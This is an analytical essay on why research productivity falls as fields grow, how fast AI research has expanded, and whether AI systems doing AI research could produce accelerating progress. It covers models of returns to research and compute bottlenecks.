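A study tested the argument on 90 million papers in 241 subjects. In a field that publishes 1,000 papers a year, the ranking of the 50 most cited papers correlates at only 0.25 with the next year's ranking. At 100,000 papers a year, the correlation is 0.74. When electrical engineering published about 10,000 papers a year, the top 0.1 per cent of papers received 1.5 per cent of the field's citations. At 100,000 papers a year, the top 0.1 per cent received 5.7 per cent.

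Large fields also tend to be older, and an old field may have settled on a few classics for good reason. In a supplement, Chu and Evans therefore compare each subject with itself over time and allow for the calendar year. A tenfold increase in papers raises the correlation by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing. A hundredfold increase would raise it by 0.18, compared with 0.49 in the simple comparison, so size seems to matter, but much less than it first appeared. They also find that the same electrical engineers cite the most famous papers more often when their field is larger, so the change is not just due to new generations with different habits.

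The share of papers that are highly disruptive (in the top 5 per cent on the disruption index) falls from 8.8 per cent in a field with 1,000 papers a year to 3.6 per cent at 10,000 and 0.6 per cent at 100,000. The number of such papers still rises, from about 88 a year to 360 and then 600. A field with a hundred times as many papers has nearly seven times as many highly disruptive ones, so on this measure crowding wastes most of the extra work but doesn't reverse progress. The index has the problems described earlier, and Chu and Evans say they cannot rule out causes other than crowding.

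Crowding probably affects some discoveries more than others. A blog post about the study, *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021), calls the study's argument plausible, except for tools that a small laboratory can easily test for itself, such as CRISPR and deep learning. Many people must take a new theory seriously before anyone can tell whether it works, so a crowded field is more likely to overlook it.

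### Grants and careers reward safe work

Institutions may also steer researchers away from the work most likely to produce a breakthrough. Chu and Evans say that publishing many articles quickly is the surest way to get tenure, and that a scientist who chose to publish less would also damage the careers of students and colleagues. They suggest that universities reward fewer, deeper papers and that leading journals set aside space for work that departs from the established classics. Grant committees that prefer predictable projects would also steer researchers away from potential breakthroughs.

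If incentives that favor safe work are the main problem, new researchers will mostly add more safe work, and the number of breakthroughs will rise much less than the number of papers. Competition may make this worse, because when applicants multiply faster than grants, everyone spends more time on applications. But better rules could raise productivity without any change in staff, which they couldn't do if the problem were that the easier discoveries had already been made.

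Academic rules can't explain the whole decline, however. Bloom and colleagues also found falling research productivity in chipmaking and seed breeding, where companies don't depend on tenure or peer review.

### When a field hires or dismisses researchers

Adding researchers lowers their average productivity through duplication, dilution and crowding. To that extent, the growing workforce causes part of the fall in productivity that it is supposed to offset. Dividing progress by the number of researchers therefore gives a poor estimate of what the last ones hired contributed.

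The table shows how much this matters for a field whose research effort has long grown by 4.3 per cent a year and which makes a 15 per cent advance every ten years. All three rows fit that history. In year zero, the field's staff suddenly doubles or halves, then grows at the old rate again.

| λ | β | Next advance if staff doubles | Next advance if staff halves | Immediate loss of pace if staff falls by 10% |
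|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 5.5 years | 17.0 years | 10% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 7.3 years | 13.6 years | 5% |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 8.5 years | 11.8 years | 3% |

If depletion and the burden of knowledge explain all of the extra effort, λ is 1 and losing a tenth of the staff slows progress by a tenth. If λ is 0.5, the same loss slows progress by only half as much, because the remaining researchers duplicate less work and compete with fewer new papers. If growth in staff caused all of the decline in ability that Ekerdt and Wu estimate, that decline alone would give a λ of about 0.55. But a cut raises average ability only if the less able researchers leave. If the ablest leave first, perhaps because they have the best offers elsewhere, the cut slows progress more than the table shows.

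If the staff halves and never catches up with its old path, the field eventually falls about sixteen years behind in every row. When λ is 1, the pace drops sharply, but the field then faces easier problems than it otherwise would have, so the pace recovers fairly quickly. When λ is 0.25, the drop is small but lasts much longer.

A long hiring freeze would help show which causes matter most. If depletion were a cause, productivity would keep falling as researchers used up the easier discoveries. If duplication, dilution and crowding were the whole explanation, productivity would stop falling soon after the number of researchers stopped growing.

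## Has growth in AI research staff shortened the time between AI breakthroughs?

AI research has grown rapidly since about 2010, so if adding researchers shortens the time between breakthroughs, the effect should be easier to see in AI than in most fields. The gaps have shortened on some lists of AI breakthroughs, stayed about the same on others, and lengthened on the strictest. None of the lists has enough entries to settle the question.

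### How fast the field has grown

Attendance at the largest machine-learning conference, Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), rose from 1,354 in 2010 to about 26,400 in 2025, according to a NeurIPS fact sheet (2025). That is growth of 22 per cent a year, which doubles attendance every three and a half years. Growth was fastest between 2012 and 2019, at 34 per cent a year, and has averaged 13 per cent since. But the conference was already so large that attendance rose by about 6,600 in 2025 alone, more than the number who attended in 2016.

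Attendance is only a rough guide to the number of researchers. It jumped in 2020, when the conference moved online and nobody had to travel. Another guide is the number of papers submitted. NeurIPS received 21,575 in 2025, and FrenchWeb's *NeurIPS 2026* puts the 2024 figure at more than 15,000, so submissions rose by at most 44 per cent. The main computer-vision conference, CVPR, received 16,092 submissions for 2026, up 24 per cent on 2025. According to the Computer Vision Foundation's *CVPR 2026 Fields 16,000+ Paper Submissions on Technical Advances in AI* (2026), submissions have more than doubled in five years, an average growth rate of at least 15 per cent a year. However, submissions can grow faster than staff if each researcher writes more papers.

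Growth looks slower over longer periods. According to Paper Copilot's *nips statistics*, NeurIPS accepted 90 papers in 1987 and 5,290 in 2025, an average increase of 11 per cent a year. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, found that AI papers and patents have doubled about every ten years over the long run, or about 7 per cent growth a year. Since 2012, however, patents have doubled every two and a half to three years.

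Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, also found that AI's share of computer-science papers rose from 40 per cent in 2017 to over 55 per cent in 2025, so the number of AI papers grew about 4 per cent a year faster than the number in computer science as a whole. Their definition of AI is broad and includes fuzzy logic, recommender systems and QR codes, so research on neural networks alone may have grown much faster.

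The table compares these rates with Bloom and colleagues' estimates for chips and the American economy, and with UNESCO's count of the world's researchers.

| Measure | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS attendance | 2010–2025 | 22% |
| CVPR submissions | Five years to 2026 | At least 15% |
| Papers accepted at NeurIPS | 1987–2025 | 11% |
| AI papers and patents | Long run | 7% |
| Intel's research effort | 1971–2014 | 15% |
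| Research effort on chips | 1971–2014 | 7% |
| American research effort | Since the 1930s | 4% |
| Researchers worldwide | 2014–2018 | 3% |

These figures may understate the growth in AI research effort. Conference counts exclude people at AI companies who don't publish, as well as spending on computers, which Bloom and colleagues would convert into the number of researchers the money could have hired. Douglas and Verstyuk report that the revenue of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI processors, rose from the equivalent of 3 per cent of total American investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18 per cent in 2022. Some of Nvidia's processors went to video games or to running finished AI systems, but spending on AI research must have grown considerably faster than the number of people doing it.

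### Is the growth unprecedented?

Alexander called the growth in AI researchers unprecedented for a scientific field. NeurIPS attendance has grown about three times as fast as research effort on chips and about seven times as fast as the world's research workforce. But these figures compare AI's most popular conference with a whole industry and with all of science. Intel is a closer match for NeurIPS, since both started small and came to dominate an expanding field. Intel's research effort grew by 15 per cent a year for more than four decades. AI papers and patents, the broadest measure, have grown over the long run at about the same rate as chip research.

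High percentage growth is common in young fields. A speciality that goes from ten people to 1,000 in fifteen years has grown by an average of 36 per cent a year. AI is more unusual because it has kept growing so fast with tens of thousands of people already in it. The evidence supports calling this growth exceptional for a field of that size, but not unprecedented.

Even exceptionally fast growth in research effort may not keep shortening the time between breakthroughs. In a model that treats research as a search for records, the mean wait for the next record depends on how fast cumulative effort grows. If effort follows NeurIPS attendance, that wait would eventually settle at about three and a half years with the 2012 to 2019 growth rate, and about eight and a half years with the slower rate since. The recent slowdown would therefore eventually lengthen the wait, even though the field is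 still adding thousands of people a year. Under a square-root law, by contrast, the intervals would keep shrinking at either growth rate.

### What the lists of breakthroughs show

The gaps between the latest landmarks on Alexander's list in Astral Codex Ten shrink from seven years to five and then two. Lu and colleagues list three breakthroughs over much the same period, spaced five years apart: AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep-learning boom in 2012; the transformer in 2017; and large language models, whose expansion they date from 2022.

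Some of the difference arises because Alexander dates deep learning to 2010 and Lu and colleagues date it to 2012, so the wait for the transformer is seven years on Alexander's list and five on the other. They also choose different breakthroughs for 2022. Alexander chooses training on human feedback and groups large language models with the transformer, while Lu and colleagues count large language models as a separate breakthrough.

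The choice of advances matters even more. Some forecasters count only about one major conceptual breakthrough a decade. If deep learning and the transformer are the only recent advances that qualify, the interval has lengthened from seven years between the two to at least nine since the transformer. A looser list would add attention, the transformer's central mechanism, which researchers introduced for machine translation in 2014.

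| List | Dates since 2010 | Gaps in years | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astral Codex Ten, all recent landmarks | 2010, 2017, 2022, 2024 | 7, 5, 2 | Shortening |
| Lu and colleagues | 2012, 2017, 2022 | 5, 5 | Level |
| Deep learning and the transformer only | 2010, 2017 | 7, then at least 9 | Lengthening |
| All recent landmarks plus attention | 2010, 2014, 2017, 2022, 2024 | 4, 3, 5, 2 | Unclear |

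The long gap before 2010 depends just as much on which breakthroughs are listed. Alexander lists nothing between networks with several layers in 1967 and modern deep learning in 2010. Many histories would include the 1986 work that popularised backpropagation, the standard method of training such networks, and the long short-term memory network of 1997, which handled text and speech before the transformer. Adding those two splits the 43-year gap into gaps of 19, 11 and 13 years. Intervals still shorten over the whole period, but by much less.

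Alexander's list covers only breakthroughs that led to today's chatbots, so it leaves out others such as AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the structure of proteins and changed what biologists could do. The list may also divide recent advances more finely than old ones. It has separate entries for training on human feedback and for step-by-step reasoning, but a historian in 2050 might count them as one refinement of the language model.

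*A Bear Case*, an essay from 2025, applies a much stricter standard. It predicts that known methods will fall short of AGI and that the important breakthrough is still to come, probably in the 2030s, although it suggests that few further insights are needed. Step-by-step reasoning wouldn't count by this standard, because the essay predicts that it will work well only where answers are easy to check. The essay also says its predictions might fail if AI solved mathematics. One of the tests it discusses is FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. AI systems' scores on FrontierMath have risen substantially since early 2025, but neither Alexander nor Lu and colleagues name any landmark after 2024 that would explain the gain. It may have come from smaller improvements and more computing power, or from a breakthrough that people haven't yet singled out.

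### How much can six dates tell us?

Even if everyone agreed on Alexander's list, it would be weak evidence about the rate of breakthroughs. Its six landmarks leave five gaps. If we date the first neural networks to 1955, those gaps cover 69 years and average about fourteen years. If breakthroughs arrive at random at a constant average rate, the 95 per cent confidence interval for that rate, based on five gaps, runs from about 0.3 to 2 times the estimate. The true average gap could therefore be anywhere from about seven to about 42 years.

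The recent landmarks come closer together than the early ones, but this is only weak evidence that the rate has risen. If the rate had been constant since 1955, chance would bunch the dates at least this strongly towards the present about one time in thirteen. The calculation also doesn't allow for the possibility that Alexander listed recent advances in finer detail.

It is even harder to tell how much the extra researchers contributed. Average NeurIPS attendance was about 4.6 times as high in 2018–2024 as in 2011–2017. If breakthroughs rose in proportion to staff, the second period should have had 4.6 times as many as the first. If they rose with the square root of staff, it should have had about twice as many, and if the time between breakthroughs stayed constant, the same number. Alexander's list has one breakthrough in the first period and two in the second. That ratio matches the square-root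 prediction, but with so few breakthroughs, its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about a tenth to more than a hundred, which includes all three possibilities.

Distinguishing a doubled rate from chance would take roughly 14 breakthroughs in one period and 28 in the next. A list of AI breakthroughs could be that long only if it included much smaller advances, which might follow a different pattern from the breakthroughs that change the field.

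### Many small improvements

There may be no sharp line between breakthroughs and ordinary progress. The transformer looks like a sudden leap compared with the simple networks of the 1960s, but much less so compared with the systems it replaced. It built on attention and on skip connections, which make very deep networks easier to train by letting signals bypass some layers, and it added several new refinements. A chart of how well the best language models predict text shows no obvious jump when the transformer arrived, though progress may have become somewhat faster afterwards.

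Douglas and Verstyuk combined results on 8,858 pairs of tasks and datasets into a single index of AI performance. The index rises when a system beats the previous best result or when researchers introduce a new test, and it has doubled every two and a half to three years. The broadest of the ten daily rises they single out included improved results on only 43 of the pairs. The "AI winters", when funding and interest collapsed, do not look like outliers in their analysis, which relies mainly on papers and patents for those years.

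If most progress comes from small improvements, the time between breakthroughs depends mainly on which improvements people decide to name. More researchers could then speed up progress by producing more small improvements each year, without visibly changing the time between breakthroughs. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* assumes that 80 per cent of research output depends on labour and 20 per cent on computing, because research organisations spend about 80 per cent of their income on pay. Doubling the number of researchers would then raise output by 74 per cent, and doubling computing power would raise it by 15 per cent. But these shares describe research organisations in general, and the labour figures cover all computing occupations, not just AI researchers.

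However, performance can rise smoothly even when the underlying ideas change suddenly, because a new approach often starts out worse than the old one and people switch to it only when it becomes slightly better. In machine translation, neural networks worked on quite different principles from the complex hand-designed systems they quickly overtook from 2014 onward. Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that new paradigms have been useful because they let researchers keep turning more computing power into better results after an old method had stopped doing so. If so, a breakthrough would show up as a trend that continues when it would otherwise have flattened.

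### Does AI's success narrow the search?

Lu and colleagues argue that a breakthrough can make the next one harder by drawing too many researchers to the same ideas. Chu and Evans had already linked larger fields to slower turnover among famous papers, and James Evans co-wrote both studies. Lu and colleagues studied 7.2 million English-language computer-science papers published between 1990 and 2025, tracking the words in their abstracts, the researchers who changed subject, and the peer reviews that papers received.

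They took the ten most distinctive keywords from each abstract and used the Gini coefficient to measure how unequally papers were spread across them. The coefficient is zero when every keyword appears equally often and approaches one when a few dominate. It stayed near 0.26 until 2017, even through the deep-learning boom that began in 2012, and then rose to 0.33 by 2025. Growth in the literature can raise the coefficient by itself, because common words accumulate while new rare ones keep appearing. But computer science also grew before 2017 while the coefficient stayed flat, so growth probably doesn't explain the whole rise. Inequality in citations also increased, from 0.60 to a peak of 0.69.

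*Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* tracks changes of subject by labelling each author's work in each year as AI, systems or theory. Authors changed label 918,862 times, and 53.8 per cent of those changes were into AI. Even if as many authors had left AI as entered it, the share could have been as high as 50 per cent. AI therefore had a net gain of at least about 70,000 switches over the 36 years. More authors switched into AI than out of it in every year, so the movement began long before the transformer.

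The study found that researchers were most likely to switch to AI at an academic age of 31.8, meaning 31.8 years after their first paper. Someone who first published at 25 would be nearly 57 by then, so the result suggests that senior researchers moved into AI, although the study describes them as mid-career.

The peer-review evidence has a similar weakness. Reviewers' average confidence in their judgements fell from 3.9 to 2.9 on a five-point scale between 2017 and 2025. But of the conferences whose dates Lu and colleagues give, only the International Conference on Learning Representations supplied reviews from before 2021. They rescaled the scores for each conference, but the decline could still partly reflect a change in which conferences the data include. They also simulated a rule that makes authors who submit more papers review more, and found that it narrowed the range of accepted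 topics. The simulation penalizes a paper 7.5 times as much for distance from a reviewer's taste as for the same distance from its author's expertise, so the narrowing depends heavily on that assumption.

### Do new ideas fade faster after each breakthrough?

The claim most relevant to the time between AI breakthroughs is that each one is exhausted faster than the last. Lu and colleagues treat every noun as an idea. A noun enters their count once it has appeared in at least ten papers in each of two successive years, and leaves after three years without meeting that standard. The share of nouns that were new rose sharply after AlexNet and again after the transformer, and fell after each rise. The total number of nouns in use also rose towards a higher ceiling after each breakthrough, then dropped below it, modestly after AlexNet and severely after the transformer.

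New nouns are a poor measure of new ideas. "Transformer" and "attention" were ordinary words long before 2017, so one of the most important ideas in AI could appear without adding a new noun. The name of a minor dataset, however, counts as an idea if enough papers use it. Lu and colleagues found the same pattern using noun phrases, which helps with terms such as "attention mechanism" but still counts names rather than ideas.

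The ten-paper threshold is another problem because ten papers were a much larger share of computer science in 1990 than in 2025. A rare old word can now qualify as a new idea simply because more papers are published each year. The latest figures may have the opposite bias, since the data come from a December 2025 copy of the database that probably lacked some of that year's papers. Missing papers would leave some nouns below the threshold and make the number of active ideas appear to decline at the end.

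The study fits separate curves to the years before 2012, from 2012 to 2017, and after 2017. Each curve has six adjustable parameters that set its starting level, ceiling, speed of growth and later decline. The middle period contains at most six annual figures, so its curve could fit them closely even if there were no real cycle. The claim that exhaustion is getting steeper therefore depends mainly on comparing the drop after AlexNet with the drop after the transformer.

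The third cycle, that of large language models, isn't finished. Lu and colleagues see the number of active ideas beginning to bend downward before reaching its new ceiling, but they accept that the years since 2022 are too few for a definite claim. They also don't fit a separate curve to those years. Language models spread during the period used for the transformer, so the data can't cleanly separate the end of one wave from the start of the next.

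Lu and colleagues found that new ideas came in waves in structural biology too. They surged as cryo-electron microscopy, a way of imaging frozen molecules, reached near-atomic resolution in the 2010s, and again, more weakly, from late 2018, when AlphaFold first appeared. This supports the view that new methods bring waves of new ideas, but not the view that each wave is larger than the last. AlphaFold also revived questions that researchers had almost abandoned, so a breakthrough can increase the variety of ideas in a field as well as reduce it.

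The narrowing of attention since 2017 is the most convincing of these results, but it doesn't show that the next breakthrough will take longer. As AI's share of computer science grew, the share of papers on other subjects fell from 60 to 45 per cent. If the total number of papers rose by more than a third over those years, the number on other subjects still grew. The breakthroughs Lu and colleagues list have so far come at regular intervals, and the researchers say they cannot predict the next one.

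This narrowing may delay the next breakthrough, depending partly on where new methods come from. Lu and colleagues think researchers build them from ideas that the dominant method hasn't yet absorbed, so a field that converges on one approach runs short of such ideas. Alexander expects that the leading laboratories already have plenty of alternatives but won't risk pursuing them while larger language models keep improving. If he is right, the length of the current interval between breakthroughs depends less on the number of researchers than on how long the present method keeps working.

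## What happens when AI systems do AI research?

Most fields get more research effort by hiring people, and their discoveries do little to change how many people they can hire. If AI systems do AI research, each improvement lets the same computers do more research, which speeds up the next improvement. Ideas still get harder to find, so this feedback doesn't guarantee that progress will accelerate. Progress accelerates if r, the returns to research, is above 1, and published estimates of r for AI software range from below 1 to above it.

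### How the feedback works

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) starts at the point where AI systems can do every task in AI research. It keeps the stock of computers fixed, so only the software can improve.

A company with enough computing power to train a leading AI model can then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and Forethought expects that number to reach many millions within a few years. By comparison, perhaps hundreds of thousands of people now do some kind of AI software research. The copies may be inefficient at first. If each needs thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million of them would do the work of only a few thousand people. Better software would then reduce the time they need.

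Suppose a set of computers can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month, and the ideas in two papers double the software's efficiency. After two months, the same computers can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress slows even though the number of researchers doubles each time.

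If the second doubling takes only three papers, the pair finish it in a month and a half. If the number of papers needed keeps rising by half, each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the last. By this arithmetic, efficiency would become infinite eight months after the start, so physical limits or something else must eventually slow progress. If the number of papers needed instead doubles each time, every doubling of efficiency takes two months.

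### Why the threshold is 1

When human research effort grows at a steady rate, technology eventually grows at r times that rate, so any positive r gives a constant interval between advances. With AI researchers on fixed hardware, a 1 per cent rise in efficiency also adds 1 per cent to research effort. Technology and effort therefore grow at the same rate, and growth can be steady only if r is 1. Otherwise, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

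| r | Work for each doubling, relative to the last | Time for each doubling, relative to the last | First five doublings, in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 30, 60, 120, 240, 480 |
| 0.7 | 2.7 | 1.35 | 30, 40, 54, 73, 98 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 |
| 1.2 | 1.8 | 0.89 | 30, 27, 24, 21, 19 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 0.63 | 30, 19, 12, 8, 5 |

If each doubling of efficiency counts as a breakthrough, the last column gives the intervals between breakthroughs. Progress can be fast for a while even when r is below 1. When r is 0.7, five doublings take just under ten months and make the software 32 times as efficient. Forethought suggests that leading AI systems may improve at roughly this rate today, partly because of growing hardware.

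Companies will probably keep buying computers, and more computers can run more AI researchers. If r is below 1 and computing power grows at a steady rate, software efficiency eventually grows r/(1 − r) times as fast. With r at 0.7 and computing power growing by 10 per cent a year, efficiency would grow by about 23 per cent a year. If humans did the research instead and their number grew by 10 per cent a year, efficiency would grow by only 7 per cent a year. The interval between advances would be constant in both cases, but with AI researchers it would be less than a third as long.

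*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes feedback from the rest of the economy in its model. Advances in one branch of research help others, and higher output pays for more research. In its simulation, based on trends in AI progress, growth became explosive within six years when AI systems did all software research and only 5 per cent of the work in other sectors.

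The feedback is much weaker while people still do most of the work. Suppose AI systems supply a quarter of all research effort, the human staff stays the same size, and either can replace the other. A 1 per cent gain in efficiency then adds only 0.25 per cent to total effort, so progress accelerates only if r is above 4. This threshold falls towards 1 as AI systems' share of the work rises.

### How fast AI methods are improving

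Researchers usually estimate r by comparing algorithmic progress with growth in research staff. Algorithmic progress is the fall in the computation needed to reach a given level of AI performance. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) reports that algorithmic efficiency has improved about threefold a year over the past decade, or about sixfold by a newer method that combines results from many benchmarks.

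Most of these estimates concern the computation needed to train a model. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that the computation needed to run a model matters more for the feedback, because it determines how many AI researchers the computers can support. The best estimate of this comes from the prices of openly available models that reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions. Adjusted for better hardware, these prices imply that the computation needed fell 3.2-fold a year (90 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 6.8). Because this estimate covers few models over a short period, Tadepalli combines it with three estimates for training and arrives at 2.5-fold a year.

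Staff at leading AI laboratories has grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022. Tadepalli divides the logarithm of the efficiency gain by the logarithm of staff growth and gets an r of about 1.07 from unrounded figures. The table shows how much r changes with the measure of progress.

| Measure of algorithmic progress | Gain per year | r, if staff grows 2.4-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Many benchmarks combined | 6-fold | 2.1 |
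| Running language models | 3.2-fold | 1.4 |
| Training language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.2 |
| Training image-recognition systems | 2.5-fold | 1.1 |
| Training language models, only gains that don't depend on scale | 1.09-fold | 0.1 |

The last row comes from researchers who retrained old designs with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, which combines a 2,700-fold gain from changes whose benefit depends on the scale of training with only a 2.6-fold gain that was independent of scale. If that is right, researchers made most of their progress by finding methods that suited ever larger computers, and progress on fixed hardware could be much slower than the usual estimates suggest.

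The estimate of r depends as much on which researchers are counted. If research effort grew by 22 per cent a year, as attendance at the NeurIPS conference did, algorithmic progress of 2.5-fold a year would imply an r of about 4.6. Leading laboratories may have grown partly by hiring people already doing AI research elsewhere, so their staff numbers may exaggerate the growth in total effort. But many conference attendees don't work on the leading systems, so attendance may be just as misleading.

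The ratio also assumes that research and technology have grown steadily for a long time. The number of laboratory staff began to grow much faster after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and technology takes time to respond. Comparing the two recent growth rates could therefore underestimate r. The periods don't match either, since the figures on running costs cover only April 2024 to November 2025.

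### What the estimates of r show

Erdil and colleagues estimated r for computer chess from improvements made between 2013 and 2024 to Stockfish, an open-source chess program. They and other researchers have made similar estimates for several kinds of software. The ranges for chess and for Tadepalli's estimate are 95 per cent intervals, and the earlier range for image recognition is a 90 per cent interval.

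| Software | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | |
| Image recognition, earlier estimate | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Image recognition, later estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Learning from less data by trial and error | 1.6 | |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Solvers for logical puzzles | 3.5 | |
| AI systems, Tadepalli's estimate | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

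Most of the central estimates are above 1, which is some evidence that AI software research could sustain an accelerating loop. But several ranges include values below 1, and the estimates are less independent than they look because they share problems. Erdil and colleagues found that different ways of modelling random fluctuations led to substantially different values of r. Some of these fields are much narrower than the work of improving a general AI system. Easy ideas may run out sooner in a narrow field, or researchers may find improvements there that have no equivalent elsewhere.

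Forethought puts r for AI software at about 1 to 4. This is higher than most of the direct estimates because Forethought makes two adjustments. It includes methods that improve a model after its initial training or let it produce answers faster, and it counts new abilities as well as lower costs. Forethought thinks each adjustment could as much as double r, but it hasn't measured either effect. It then lowers the range to about 0.5 to 2 for fixed hardware, which again leaves both outcomes possible.

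### Four per cent against 25-fold

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) make a broader argument that doesn't require r to be above 1. They estimate that human research effort grows by at most 4 per cent a year, while AI research effort grows at least 25-fold. Once AI systems do about as much research as people, total effort would therefore start to grow far faster than it ever has.

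The human figure comes from Bloom and colleagues' estimates of the effective number of researchers. The AI figure combines two trends. The computing power available for running AI systems grows about 2.5-fold a year and their running efficiency grows about tenfold, which together would allow 25 times as many copies each year. The tenfold figure is consistent with the fall in the price of running a model as capable as GPT-3.5, from $20 to about $0.04 per million tokens (fragments of text) in less than three years.

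The main objection is that the two figures use different units. The figure for AI rises when AI systems run on more computers or better software, but the figure for humans doesn't rise when researchers get better tools. A chemist who can simulate a reaction overnight instead of spending a month in the laboratory still counts as one researcher. MacAskill and Moorhouse try to use a common unit by defining AI research effort as the number of people who could make the same contribution. But they calculate the growth of that effort from the number of AI copies the computers could run, and they acknowledge that people may disagree about whether research output would rise in proportion to the number of copies.

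The price of running a model also reflects cheaper hardware and competition between suppliers. If we replace the tenfold gain with the 3.2-fold gain estimated from openly available models, which excludes hardware, AI effort grows about eightfold a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that their figure is more likely to be too low, because companies can use better methods to build more capable systems instead of running more copies of the same one.

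They also say that AI effort grows 600 times as fast as human effort, which exaggerates the gap. The figure compares a 2,400 per cent rise with a 4 per cent rise over one year, and the ratio would be different over a month or a decade. At these rates, AI effort doubles about every two and a half months and human effort every 18 years. AI effort therefore doubles about 80 times as often, or about 50 times as often if it grows eightfold a year. Even 50 times is an enormous difference, so correcting the comparison doesn't change the direction of the argument.

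Fast growth in AI systems' research has little effect on total effort while they do little of the work. Suppose people contribute 1,000 units of research and AI systems contribute one. If the human part grows by 4 per cent each year and the AI part grows 25-fold each year, total effort rises by 6 per cent in the first year, 60 per cent in the second and almost tenfold in the third. Slow progress today is therefore weak evidence against rapid progress a few years later, as long as AI systems can take over the tasks that people still do.

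MacAskill and Moorhouse also allow for ideas getting harder to find. They calculate that fitting a century of ordinary technological progress into a decade would take a 600-fold increase in research effort, or about one doubling a year. Fivefold annual growth would be enough for more than 300 years of progress in the decade. In a footnote, they consider a case in which many experiments must run one after another, so extra researchers add less and less. A ten-million-fold rise in effort would then speed up progress only about 13-fold, even before allowing for harder ideas, and they accept that the case for a century of progress in a decade would no longer be clear.

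### Experiments need computers too

AI systems that do AI research need computers for experiments as well as for thinking, because they have to test their ideas by training models. Estimates of r that count only staff attribute all the progress to people, although the computing power available to them was also growing. Erdil and colleagues list this omission as one way researchers can misjudge the inputs to software progress.

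The size of the error depends on how much computing contributes to research. Suppose labour accounts for 80 per cent of research output and computing for 20 per cent, as Douglas and Verstyuk assumed, and the computing power available for experiments has grown fourfold a year, about as fast as the largest training runs. Tadepalli's r of 1.07 drops to about 0.95. If computing power stops growing and experiments still need as much of it, better software can speed up only the labour part of research, and the strength of the feedback falls further, to about 0.76. These figures are only illustrative, but they show that a modest role for experiments could change the outcome.

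Better software may also reduce the computation each experiment needs. If a method lets researchers train the same model with a tenth of the computation, they can run ten times as many tests on the same machines. Forethought adds that researchers can learn a lot from small experiments. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth of its training computation. AI systems could also design experiments more carefully and stop unpromising ones early. On the other hand, larger computers have repeatedly let researchers work at new scales, where nobody had yet looked for the easy improvements. Researchers would lose that opportunity if hardware stayed fixed.

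The largest training runs can last for months, and a new generation of AI researchers can't start work until its training is complete. In simple economic models, growth can approach infinity at a finite date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that this can happen only if the time needed to go once around the loop, from one generation of AI to the next, rapidly falls towards zero. Otherwise, progress may still be faster than exponential.

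Companies could use part of each gain in efficiency to shorten training. If efficiency rises 30-fold, a company could train a model ten times as large in a third of the time, cutting two months of training to about three weeks. The company would give up some capability for speed, so training time would probably delay an acceleration but needn't prevent one.

### Tasks that only people can do

If AI systems can't do some part of research, people will have to do it at their own speed. If AI systems instantly did a task that takes up 20 per cent of a researcher's time, the researcher would get only 25 per cent more done, because the remaining work would take as long as before.

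The limit is less severe if extra output on one task can partly make up for a shortage on another. For example, a researcher who can run many more experiments may not need to think as carefully about which ones to run. The table shows the greatest possible increase in research output when AI systems do their share of the work at no cost. The last column uses the degree of substitution between tasks that Tadepalli takes from a published model of AI and economic growth.

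| Share of tasks AI systems can do | Maximum output if tasks can't replace one another | Maximum output with partial replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 times | 2 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 6 times |
| 80% | 5 times | 60 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 370 times |

Automating the last few tasks therefore matters much more than automating the first few. How well tasks can replace one another also matters a great deal, but estimates for AI research range from no substitution to fairly easy substitution.

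### Copies may duplicate one another's work

A thousand copies of an AI system may add much less than a thousand different people would. Copies with the same training may favour the same ideas and make the same mistakes. This duplication lowers λ, the immediate gain from a larger staff. Because r is λ divided by β, halving λ halves r.

Copies of an AI system might also coordinate better than people, because they can share results immediately and avoid pursuing the same leads. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that the thousandth copy is as able as the first, whereas Ekerdt and Wu found that a growing human workforce brings in less able researchers.

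We can't tell from historical data which effect is stronger. Estimates of r from human research include the effect of duplication among people, but don't measure it separately. In the data for the American economy, research effort and technology rose together so closely that, according to Erdil and colleagues, 66 years of observations contain about as much information on λ and β separately as three independent observations. We therefore can't easily adjust r for a workforce of copies.

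### A model that separates ability from efficiency

In the standard idea production function, a large number of weak researchers is equivalent to a smaller number of strong ones. This implies that enough first-year computer-science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and builds a model with two kinds of progress, capability and efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI systems can do, and efficiency is how much they produce on those tasks per unit of computing.

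For progress to accelerate with fixed computers and staff, AI systems must improve fast enough in both efficiency and capability. If only efficiency improves, AI systems produce more and more on the tasks they can already do, but the tasks that still need people slow research down. If only capability improves, the same computers have to handle more and more tasks, so they can spend less time on each. The efficiency requirement is the familiar one that r must be above 1. Capability has a similar requirement, which is that each doubling of cumulative research must at least double the limit that human-only tasks place on research output.

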